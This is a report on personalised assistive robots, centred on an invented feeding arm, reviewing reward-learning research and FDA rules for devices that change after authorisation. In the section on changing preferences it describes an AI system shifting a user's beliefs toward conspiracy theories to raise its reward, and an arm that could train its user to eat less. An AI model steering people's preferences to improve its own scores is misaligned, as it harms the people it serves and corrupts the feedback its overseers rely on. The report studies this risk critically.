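The robot did even worse at scratching an itch than at feeding. The network predicted 92.8% of the test choices correctly, but the resulting policy succeeded only 1.3% of the time. In a separate feeding comparison, the team hid the food from the reward model but still judged the movements by what happened to the food. Success fell from 97% to 4% because the arm spilled the food on the way to the mouth. That leaves the person hungry, whereas a spoon behind the head could injure them.

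*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to a well-known result from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay to the right. Software trained on the game could learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

The feeding experiments involved no real people, and a weighted sum of two features allows far fewer mistakes of this kind than a neural network does. Large learned reward models such as Robometer allow more. The failed attempts in Robometer's training data should help, because Tien and colleagues traced the feeding error to a lack of varied examples. But few recordings are likely to show a robot putting a spoon behind someone's head.

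### The user cannot show what they mean

Many people who need an assistive robot cannot demonstrate what they want from it. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants the cup upright but can only keep it from tipping over completely.

How the software interprets this depends on what it assumes the person could have done instead:

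$$P(\xi \mid R, \Xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} e^{\beta R(\xi')}}$$

Here ξ is the movement the person showed, R is a candidate reward function, β is the rationality parameter and Ξ is the set of movements the software assumes the person could have made.

In the coffee example, suppose that five movements spill 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the coffee, and that the person's best effort spills 75%. One candidate objective scores the share of coffee kept, and the other scores the share spilled. Set β to 5 and start the software with equal odds on the two objectives. If it assumes that all five movements were available, the demonstration has a probability of 1.7% under "keep the coffee" and 20.5% under "spill it", so the software calculates odds of about twelve to one that the person wants to spill the coffee. If it assumes that only the two worst movements were available, the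 demonstration's probabilities become 78% and 22%, and the software correctly favours "keep the coffee".

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, software that overestimates a person's abilities becomes certain of the wrong objective, while software that underestimates them learns nothing. To avoid overestimating, they compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements. Waiting for the person to show their full range of movements would take too long. In their example of a user with just two possible movements, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations.

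The researchers tested the method with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint arm. The set-up made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. A standard method learned to copy the flawed demonstrations. The new method came closer to the true objective, and the students preferred it (p < .01). However, the researchers had designed these limits themselves. A real impairment differs from person to person and may get worse as a meal goes on.

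If a user's hand drifts forward on the joystick, the invented arm could gradually infer that they like the fork close to their face. The arm could allow for the drift if it were told about the impairment, but users may not want to share that. One participant in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* said that the robot "shouldn't know...our disabilities", and participants generally wanted it to learn their needs and preferences instead. Disabilities are hard to separate from needs and preferences if the software has to work out whether a movement was a choice or the best the person could do.

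Research with the relevant users is still limited. Shankar and colleagues recruited people with severe paralysis, but they deliberately excluded feeding and complex handovers, and a hidden operator controlled the robot's arm.

### The user is still finding out what they want

Someone who has never been fed by a robot may not know which approach they prefer. On the first day they might pick the slow one because it feels safer, and only later find that it makes meals exhausting.

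Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, modelled this as a game with four options, each succeeding with a fixed but unknown probability. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person suggests an option, and the robot carries out that option or another. Only the person sees whether it succeeded, so the robot has to infer from the suggestions which options are good.

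The table gives the average change in the number of successes compared with having no robot.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot assumes the person already knows what they want | Robot has the right model of how the person learns |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with occasional random tries | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Repeats a success and switches after a failure | −1.97 | +3.75 |
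| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | −0.19 | +0.60 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +1.28 | +2.43 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −1.50 | −0.71 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew what they wanted was worse than no help for four of the five types of learner. The near-optimal learner had little to gain from any robot, and the team attributes that learner's small loss in the last column to their approximate training method.

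Chan and colleagues also prove that a robot which always carries out the person's most frequent choice can get permanently stuck on a poor option. Once the person and the robot settle on the same option, neither tries the alternative, so the person never finds out that it is better. An occasional careless answer is different, because further answers tend to correct it. Dennler and colleagues report that their ranking method works with noisy or inconsistent feedback, but that does not show it would work with a user who is consistently mistaken.

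In a version where the robot could act without waiting for a suggestion, the best policies first tried all the options for the person, then watched what the person chose, then settled on one. This is sensible in a game, but a feeding arm that did the same would try approaches near the user's face that they had not asked for. A cautious designer would limit such trials, and some users would then stay with whatever they chose on a nervous first day. The experiment used only simulated learners, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often.

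### Preferences change, and the robot can change them

A user's needs may change after the arm has learned them. If a progressive illness weakens someone's neck, a stopping distance that suited them in March may be dangerous by September. In principle, new feedback would correct the distance. The harder problem is that the robot can influence the preferences it learns from.

In one example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI system can show conspiracy material to a man called Bob. At first Bob would score this at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 on the first step, recovers it on the second and is ahead from the third. If it plans more than two steps ahead, its best strategy is always to convert him.

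Holding the system to Bob's initial preferences does not solve the problem. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will act to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Retraining the system may not help either, because Bob may repeat the preferences it has reinforced.

The team compared eight possible objectives for such a system. All of them either encouraged undesirable influence or were so cautious that the system often could not act. One cautious objective allows influence only if every possible version of the person would prefer the outcome to the system doing nothing. That safeguard would probably be weak for a feeding arm, because doing nothing could leave the person without a meal, and almost any behaviour that delivers food is better than that.

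The invented arm plans one approach at a time, so it has little scope to change its user over the long term. A manufacturer could give it an incentive to do so by training it to maximise mealtime ratings over several months. If small meals are easier to serve well, the arm might get the highest ratings by getting the user accustomed to eating less, and the user could end up satisfied but underweight. This is speculative, and Carroll and colleagues offer theory and toy examples, not an experiment with people.

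Some newer experimental evidence suggests that a robot's behaviour affects the feedback it gets. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it tried to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm whenever they thought it necessary. Without intervention, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the rest.

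People were quicker to correct the good robot than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust the good robot and overlook its mistakes. They failed to correct 3% of the good robot's errors, compared with 11% of the poor robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections to 10% of the good robot's successful attempts, compared with 2% of the poor robot's. The researchers suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt.

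Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. A user who has got used to a clumsy feeding arm could then reinforce its clumsy movements by not correcting them. The study measured corrections over a single session, so it does not show that people's underlying preferences changed.

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a system that weighs arguments from several users and can change its decision during an interaction without retraining. It can therefore keep up with changing preferences, but this does not show whether a change was good for the user.

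### Why fault analysis misses these cases

In a failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method of fault analysis, engineers list the parts of a machine, ask how each could depart from its specification, and trace the consequences. For the hypothetical arm, the list might include a wrist sensor that reads low, a camera that loses track of the face, and software that applies the wrong step size.

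The specification requires the learning software to move the weights towards values that make the user's feedback more probable, and the software does this in the example of the caregiver protecting the user's eyes. If an engineer replayed the same feedback on an identical arm, it would arrive at the same weights. A backup processor running the same software would compute the same weights as the main one.

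Engineers could write a stricter specification that requires the learned objective to match what the user really wants, so that a wrong objective would count as a fault. They would have no way to test for that fault, because nobody has a record of the user's true weights. Tien and colleagues could tell that their learned reward was wrong because the simulated task came with the true reward. In their correction study, Bobu and colleagues chose the correct behaviour and showed it to the participants first. Neither option is available in a user's home. Engineers could instead check the learned reward against the user's past choices, but the reward that sent a spoon behind a patient's head scored 97.6% on that test.

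A full risk assessment covers more than fault analysis does. A competent team would list "fork too close to the face" as a hazard whatever the cause, and a force limit would reduce the injury from contact even if the learned weights were badly wrong. The limit would not help if food arrived while the user was still swallowing, since choking requires very little force, or if the user was left with an unfinished meal.

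The likelihood of these failures is also difficult to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails by testing many sensors, but the chance that an arm learns the wrong objective depends on who uses it, who helps them, and what those people happen to correct.

### The cost of a fixed objective

A manufacturer could avoid all of this by freezing the objective before sale, but it would still be guessing what users want without having met them. Suppose one user cannot lean forward and needs the fork to stop two centimetres away, while another has sudden head movements and needs it to stop six centimetres away. An arm that always stops at four centimetres would leave the first user unable to reach the food and put the second at risk.

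The participants in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* agreed that a feeding robot should learn about their needs. They wanted it to adapt during the meal and to let them show it some preferences beforehand, and one suggested a "teaching mode". Another request was for it to learn what size to cut the food, which affects safety as well as comfort. Participants also wanted it to recognise their voice so that it could tell their instructions from their companions' conversation, which would give them more control over the meal.

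Experiments have found benefits too. In the study by Bajcsy and colleagues, people used less force and spent less time correcting an arm that learned from their pushes. Jonnavittula and Losey got near-optimal movements from demonstrations that were all flawed, as someone with limited control of a joystick would need a robot to do. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot with the right model of its user improved results for every type of learner that had much room to improve.

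These experiments measured effort, accuracy and satisfaction. None counted injuries or followed users for months, so there is little direct evidence that learning makes assistive robots safer. Evidence that learning makes them more dangerous is also limited, because the most alarming results come from simulations.

Some personalisation does not require a learned objective. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* notes that if a robot takes a preference as an explicit input or force limit, people can change it without retraining the policy. Jaco's installer settings already work this way. But someone has to know which settings the user needs and update them when the user's condition changes.

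## What does the FDA let a manufacturer change after authorisation?

An assistive robot that keeps learning will change after the FDA has reviewed it. The FDA requires a new review for some changes to a medical device and lets the manufacturer make others without one. Since 2022, a statute has also allowed the FDA to authorise certain changes in advance.

### The ordinary rule

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the two rules that determine when a change needs a new submission. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer of a device cleared through a 510(k) must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, material or energy source.

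For a device with premarket approval, 21 CFR 814.39(a) is stricter because it leaves out the word "significantly". Any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the approval, unless an exception applies.

The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change needs a new submission. If it does not, the manufacturer records the change in its quality system, the procedures it must follow when designing, making and correcting its devices. If the invented feeding arm had needed a 510(k), its maker would only have to record the correction of a spelling mistake in the caregiver's menu, but a new motor controller that doubled the fork's speed would almost certainly need a new 510(k).

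Neither rule mentions learning, and the examples in section 807.81 are all changes that someone at the company decides to make. But the FDA also applies its guidance to software that modifies its own model, a process it calls "continuous learning". A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a change is exempt from the rules because no engineer made it.

If the invented arm were an exempt class I device, its maker would file nothing for later changes either, unless a change exceeded the limits of the exemption.

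### From a discussion paper to a statute

Filing a new submission for every significant change is slow, which is a problem for machine learning developers, who expect to retrain their models as data comes in. In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper proposing that manufacturers describe future changes in the original submission, along with the tests each change would have to pass. Reviewers would assess this plan together with the device. The FDA called it a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP.

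The agency began authorising such plans before any statute mentioned them. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first authorisations to as early as 2020.

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, giving the FDA explicit authority to clear or approve plans for future changes to a device. A manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or supplement for a change that is consistent with such a plan. The device must stay within its intended use and, if it came through a 510(k), remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older device to which its maker compared it. The FDA may attach conditions to a plan, including performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

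If a competitor's predicate is a device with a plan, Section 515C also requires the competitor to compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A later version can serve as a predicate only once the FDA has cleared it in a separate submission.

In a webinar for manufacturers, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff said that section 515C covers every type of device, with or without AI. They also stressed that a plan is optional. A manufacturer without one can keep filing a submission for each significant change.

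The FDA drafted its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in April 2023, finalised it on 4 December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA's summary of the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three parts of a plan and the same three routes to market as the 2024 text. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the 2025 version also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the 2024 text did. The details that follow come from the 2024 text, so a firm drafting a plan now should check them against the 2025 wording.

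In August 2024, the FDA issued draft guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general, which King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* describes as extending the idea to devices without AI. Another draft covers the whole life cycle of AI devices and what their marketing submissions should contain. Nichols (2025), in *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices*, still listed it as a draft in July 2025. Whether these documents are final has limited importance, because even final guidance is not binding and section 515C already applies to devices of every kind.

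### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts. The Description of Modifications lists the changes, the Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and the Impact Assessment weighs their benefits and risks. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test.

The invented arm's mouth tracker, the camera software that locates the user's mouth, would be an easy case. Suppose the arm had been cleared through a 510(k), the tracker's average error was 9 millimetres at launch, and the maker wanted to reduce it by retraining the tracker on recordings from users' homes. In the Description of Modifications, the maker would name the tracker, give the reason for the change and state the accuracy it expects to reach. The protocol would have four components, shown here with invented figures.

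| Component of the protocol | What the manufacturer describes | Example for the invented mouth tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label new data, and keep test data separate from training data | Record meals in 200 homes and reserve 50 of the homes for testing |
| Retraining | Which parts of the software may change, and what triggers retraining | Retrain the tracker after every 10,000 new meals |
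| Performance evaluation | The tests, statistics and pass marks, all fixed in advance | Average error of 6 mm or less, with no group of users worse off |
| Update procedures | How it will install the update, inform users and monitor the result | Install overnight, notify the user and caregiver, and review complaints weekly |

The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. A comparison with the most recent version alone could miss a gradual decline. If every update made the tracker half a millimetre worse for people who wear glasses, each update might look harmless, but ten would put the fork half a centimetre further off target.

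When software controls hardware, the tests must also cover the hardware. The arm's maker would therefore need to measure both where the fork stops and how well the tracker labels recorded video. If a change fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record this and leave the change out.

In the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change and explains how the planned tests address the risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. For example, a more accurate tracker would make fewer mistakes, but if the plan also allowed a faster approach, the user would have less time to turn away when a mistake did occur.

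A manufacturer can establish a plan only through a submission that ends in an FDA decision to authorise the device. An exempt class I device doesn't go through such a submission, so it can't have a plan, and no reviewer would look at the tests behind its changes.

### Suitable changes and the limits of intended use

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for a plan:

- Changes to measured performance, such as better accuracy after retraining on new data from the same population and the same type and range of input.
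- Changes to the device's inputs or compatibility, such as support for another make of camera or a new operating system.
- Certain changes to use and performance, such as adapting the device to a subgroup of its existing users after collecting more data about them.

All of these changes should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. The list is not exhaustive, and the FDA may accept a change for one device and refuse it for another with a different balance of benefit and risk.

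The law requires a modified device to stay within its intended use. The FDA also generally expects it to keep its indications for use, which describe the patients and conditions it is for. A plan could cover retraining the invented arm's tracker to work better for existing users with tremor. It probably could not cover extending the arm to people with a serious swallowing disorder, even if the new software were excellent. The FDA believes reviewers would find it hard to judge most changes to the indications in advance.

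The FDA expects that a manufacturer will generally need a new marketing submission to change an authorised plan, although a shorter type of submission, the special 510(k), may be enough for some 510(k) devices.

### What happens when a manufacturer departs from its plan

Before making a change, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the manufacturer has followed the protocol. If both are true, it documents the change and goes ahead. If the plan does not list the change, the manufacturer works out under the ordinary rule whether it needs a new submission. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer has not followed the protocol, it will probably need a new submission, because plans are meant for changes that would otherwise require one.

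If a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan, for example because retraining fails or the device does not meet the performance criteria, the FDA treats this as a deviation. A deviation would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that breaks the conditions for lawful sale. The FDA can then ask for the products to be seized or seek a court order against the company. It is not a deviation to skip a planned change or to file a new submission for it instead.

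This is a serious penalty for software that changes itself. An engineer who realises that an update falls outside the plan can stop the release, but if a robot makes the change itself while in use, the manufacturer may learn of the deviation only afterwards. The manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to build the plan's limits into the software.

### Automatic and local changes

The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether each change will be automatic (made by the software) or manual (requiring a person to act or decide at some point). They should also state whether each change will be global (the same on every device) or local (different between clinical sites or individual patients).

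Whether a change is automatic is a separate question from whether it is local. A manufacturer's servers could train an update and send the same update to every arm without human review, which would be an automatic but global change. An engineer could also make local changes by manually tuning each arm. The weights in the invented arm's reward function would change both automatically and locally.

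The FDA says only that it "will consider" plans that include automatic changes, noting that such changes add complexity and that this is an evolving area. It will take into account the benefits and risks of the device, the particular changes and its own experience with similar plans. It says it "may be helpful" for manufacturers to set "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates", and recommends that they discuss automatic updates with the agency early, through the Q-Submission Program, in which companies ask for feedback before they file. FDA staff can comment on a plan there but cannot authorise it.

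This passage rules out the view that US regulators accept only frozen software, and a manufacturer could read it as an invitation to submit a plan. But the FDA agrees only to consider a plan, not to accept it. It does not say here how wide the boundaries may be, or what evidence would show that every setting within them is safe. For instance, a boundary on the invented arm might keep the weight on clearance above 0.3. The arm's maker would still have to persuade a reviewer that 0.3 was right for people whose head control varies from day to day.

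For local changes, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify a difference. It should also say how often it expects to update the device, which can range from once a year or less for a mostly "locked" device to continuously as the device receives new data.

The agency also wants the labelling to describe the version the user has, including any site-specific changes. This is manageable for a hospital that receives two updates a year. But if an arm's weights changed at lunch and again at dinner, a printed leaflet would quickly be out of date, so the maker would probably need a display that showed the current settings in terms a caregiver could understand.

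### The 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to generate text, images or other content. The FDA says on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

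The paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The invented arm would probably not meet that definition, because its objective is a weighted sum of two features. A commercial version of FEAST, the research robot that uses a language model to edit its own behaviour, could well qualify. Katten also reports that the paper discusses devices that adjust continuously after deployment in response to local data and user interactions, which fairly describes a robot that learns from its user.

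The FDA suggests judging a function's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on an incorrect output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though both only provide information. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would be lower risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

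A feeding arm used at home would rank high on both axes, because it acts without a clinician watching and the worst outcome is choking. The second axis is an awkward fit, though, because it concerns people who rely on an incorrect output. That makes sense for advice, which a patient can question or ignore, but someone who cannot lift their arms has fewer ways to refuse a moving fork.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the scheme to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how positions on the two axes relate to device classes I, II and III, or how much testing each position would require.

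The paper proposes controlling changes mainly by repeating tests. Before sale, the manufacturer would run the device through benchmarks, which are standard tests outside the clinic, and then confirm the results in more realistic settings. After a change, it would test the same capabilities again on the modified device. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one way to arrange this. The FDA asks which changes manufacturers could handle within their own quality systems, and what should happen when an outside supplier updates the large general-purpose model that a device depends on.

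Repeating the tests would be harder for arms that had each learned different weights, because the maker would first have to decide what counted as a correct result for each user. Lenz identifies a similar gap in the paper, which does not discuss how manufacturers should write the design requirements that determine the pass marks. Lenz says this question should arguably come before any discussion of test methods.

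### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential suggestion may be that the FDA could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitored the device more closely after sale. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, asking independent clinicians to review samples of real use, and watching for a gradual decline in performance.

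Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares submissions for device manufacturers, has campaigned for this exchange since 2024. It argues that a study before sale captures one version of a device in one group of people, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It also says the exchange would save manufacturers money. Innolitics is hardly neutral, but its point about the limits of a study before sale is a good one, especially for a robot whose later versions do not exist when the study takes place.

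The argument for monitoring is weaker when the first sign of a problem could be an injury. A clinician can review a sample of written answers and correct the software before many people act on them. But if the hypothetical arm learned to offer food too quickly, monitoring would protect its user only if it detected the change before the user choked.

Lenz also raises a legal difficulty. The FDA's quality rules require new verification when a design changes after release, but generative AI may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any distinct modification to trigger verification. Lenz thinks that plans could help and that the quality rules may also need updating. She doubts that the agency will embrace the exchange, because earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps and, in her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to accept such data.

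The paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*. The report says the comments offered varied advice and competing views. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the respondents.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, responded in detail in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that different firms and reviewers would place the same device in the same position. It fears that the scheme could become a new classification system by default. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories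 instead of reducing risk.

The Chamber also objects to treating a function as riskier simply because a patient uses it. It wants the FDA to consider the safeguards between an output and a clinical decision, including review by a qualified person. That is reasonable for an app that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment, but it offers little reassurance about a feeding arm, because no clinician reviews the arm's decisions before it moves food to the user's mouth.

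A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The history of the PCCP supports the longer estimate, since the final guidance came more than five years after the 2019 discussion paper. However, the FDA authorised its first plans within about a year of the discussion paper. Decisions on individual devices may therefore show a manufacturer of learning robots what the agency will accept, well before it publishes guidance.

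## Which devices that adapt to their users have been authorised?

Long before its 2026 paper, the FDA had authorised devices that adapt to an individual user. They include a hearing aid that the wearer tunes, software that learns how much insulin someone needs, and a controller for prosthetic arms that the wearer can retrain at home. These devices give some idea of the evidence and limits the agency has accepted, although none of them infers an objective as the invented feeding arm does.

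### A hearing aid that its wearer tunes

Normally an audiologist measures a person's hearing and programs the hearing aid to match. In October 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for the Bose Hearing Aid, a pair of earbuds on a neckband that adults with mild to moderate hearing loss can set up without a hearing test. According to Innolitics' *Bose Hearing Aid*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, the wearer adjusts the aid mainly with two wheels in a phone app, one for loudness and one for the balance of treble and bass. The aid keeps those settings until the wearer changes them.

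The loudness wheel adjusts amplification in 12 frequency channels at once. Its positions match standard prescriptions for hearing losses up to moderate, so every position suits someone, though a wearer can still pick the wrong one for their own ears. Unless engineers add a similar protection to the weights in the invented arm, one-sided feedback could push them to values that suit nobody.

Other limits apply wherever the user sets the wheels. Bose checked in tests that the output never exceeds 120 decibels and that sound reaches the ear within 15 milliseconds. A sound of 120 decibels, about as loud as a nearby siren, can still damage hearing, and the FDA listed diminished hearing from over-amplification among the risks.

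Bose ran two clinical studies. In the first, 50 adults set the wheels on a simulated hearing aid in a laboratory. When they repeated the task, their settings differed by 3.9 decibels on average. Those settings also differed by an average of 5 decibels from the amplification given by NAL-NL2, a formula that audiologists apply to hearing test results.

In the second study, audiologists fitted 75 participants with a prototype. For the next month, 37 used the audiologist's settings and the other 38 chose their own. The self-fitting group chose 1.9 decibels less amplification on average than the audiologists had, and understood speech in noise no worse than the other group. In blind comparisons, the self-fitting group preferred their own settings to the audiologist's (p < .0001), but they had also had more time to get used to them.

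Nobody in the study had an adverse event, but with 38 people in the self-fitting group, the true rate could still be nearly 8% per person over the month, at the usual 95% confidence level. The FDA could accept this because it expected most problems to be minor and "reversible by modification or removal of the device". The same result would be far too weak for a device that might make someone choke.

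The decision created a new class II device type, the self-fitting air-conduction hearing aid (21 CFR 874.3325). One of its special controls requires clinical data on "the effectiveness of the self-fitting strategy". The manufacturer therefore has to show that wearers generally arrive at good settings, but nobody has to approve each wearer's settings. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for a robot that learns from its user. The FDA has since applied the same approach to software that turns compatible earphones into a hearing aid. Innolitics' *21 CFR 874.3335* lists this software as a separate class II type.

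### Software that learns insulin doses

In May 2023, the FDA cleared dosing software for the iLet, an insulin pump from the US company Beta Bionics that works with a glucose sensor on the skin. The pump is for people with type 1 diabetes, who have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and too little is also dangerous.

According to FDA (2023), the software needs only the wearer's body weight to start. It reads the glucose level and works out a dose every five minutes. Three algorithms run in parallel, one each for background insulin, corrections and meals. The wearer announces each meal and indicates whether it contains their usual amount of carbohydrate, or more, or less. The software adapts its doses to that person indefinitely, which the FDA calls "lifelong adaptive learning".

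The software does not learn what glucose level to aim for. It offers three targets, 110, 120 and 130 milligrams per decilitre, and nothing it learns about the wearer can create a fourth. Its doses also have fixed caps:

| Type of dose | Most the iLet software can command |
|---|---|
| Background insulin | 11.5 units an hour |
| Automatic correction from a sensor reading | 3 units |
| Announced meal | 24 units |
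| Any single dose | 30 units |

The older system that Beta Bionics compared the iLet to allows automatic corrections of up to 6 units, but it relies on settings such as background rates and insulin-to-carbohydrate ratios. The iLet calculates more automatically and limits each correction more tightly.

The evidence for the iLet was much stronger than for the hearing aid. Beta Bionics' main trial randomly assigned 440 adults and children at 16 US sites to the iLet or their usual care for 13 weeks. The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. In its summary, the FDA concluded that the iLet was safe compared with usual care but did not report the HbA1c results. Two people in the iLet group developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a serious complication of too little insulin. Both cases were related to failures of the infusion set, which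 carries insulin from the pump into the body.

An extension study of 46 people aged 6 to 17 supported another clearance that September. Innolitics reports that their HbA1c fell by 0.56 percentage points over 13 weeks and that the time they spent in the target range rose by 12 percentage points. The study had no control group, so the iLet may not have caused all of the improvement.

### Prosthetic arms, sleeves and exoskeletons

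The wearer of a powered prosthetic arm often controls it through electrodes that pick up signals from the muscles remaining in the limb. Those signals change when the wearer sweats, tires or puts the socket on at a slightly different angle. The Chicago company Coapt sells a controller, Complete Control, that uses pattern recognition to identify which movement the wearer is attempting. When it starts making mistakes, the wearer can press a button on the prosthesis and retrain the controller with new examples of their muscle signals.

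Retraining changes the policy but not the objective, which is still to make the movement the wearer intends. Coapt's algorithm and the available elbow, wrist and hand movements also stay the same. Coapt's instructions rule out driving and extreme sports.

The FDA cleared the first version of Coapt's controller in 2017 and the second in 2019, both times as a class II "cutaneous electrode", a type that covers any electrode on the skin. Neither clearance relied on clinical data. For the second version, Innolitics lists bench tests of electrical safety, cabling, power, connectivity and the calibration function. For the first, it found no numerical pass mark for how accurately the controller had to recognise movements. This is very little evidence for a device that learns, compared with the 440-person trial for the iLet. The FDA probably accepted it because of how the product was classified and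 what it was compared with, more than because it had considered learning controllers and judged them safe.

The Cionic Neural Sleeve, a legging that stimulates the wearer's muscles to improve their walking, is another borderline case. *AI Hits Its Stride* reports that the sleeve's machine-learning model trains first on recordings of ideal and impaired walking and is then fine-tuned, but it cites a patent filing, which is weak evidence of what is in the product. FDA (2025) describes a simpler kind of personalisation in the latest version, an exercise mode that starts stimulation when muscle activity reaches 20% of the maximum recorded during calibration.

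Exoskeletons are closer to what people usually mean by a robot. Innolitics' *PHL · Powered Exoskeleton* counted 24 cleared devices by June 2026. In August the FDA cleared another, Wandercraft's Eve, which Kessler Foundation's *FDA clears first self-balancing personal exoskeleton* (2026) describes as the first personal model that balances itself. A three-site trial supported the clearance. There is no public indication that any of these exoskeletons learns its objective from its wearer.

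### How many devices have a change control plan?

The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026). The agency warns that the list is incomplete.

Few of these devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan.

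*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of the plans had a public list of modifications, 83% a public protocol for making them and 72% a public assessment of their impact. About three quarters had a plan for notifying users, most often through changes to the labelling or instructions. These percentages count only what was made public, so a missing item may still be in the confidential submission.

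Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* found that the number of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) rose sharply in 2024, mainly for cardiovascular and radiology devices. A typical example is Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers retrained its locked model under a PCCP. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The update was therefore a single new model that the developers tested before release.

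In November 2024, Jessica Paulsen, an FDA digital health official, told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device, Healthcare Dive reported. Her slides for that meeting, *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), list what the FDA "would likely consider" in a plan for an adaptive algorithm, including how specific the planned changes can be and how the manufacturer would monitor performance across sites while allowing each to adapt locally. No authorised plan that permits automatic changes for individual patients has come to light since then, but one could exist because manufacturers do not publish their plans in full.

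Paulsen's statement is hard to reconcile with the iLet, which the FDA had cleared eighteen months earlier. The FDA said in its announcement that the iLet's algorithm "learns over time". Perhaps the agency regards the iLet as adaptive control, in which fixed rules update a few numbers for each patient, and used "adaptive AI" to mean models that retrain themselves. If so, the maker of the invented arm could argue that the arm, with its two weights and one-line update rule, is closer to the iLet than to a neural network.

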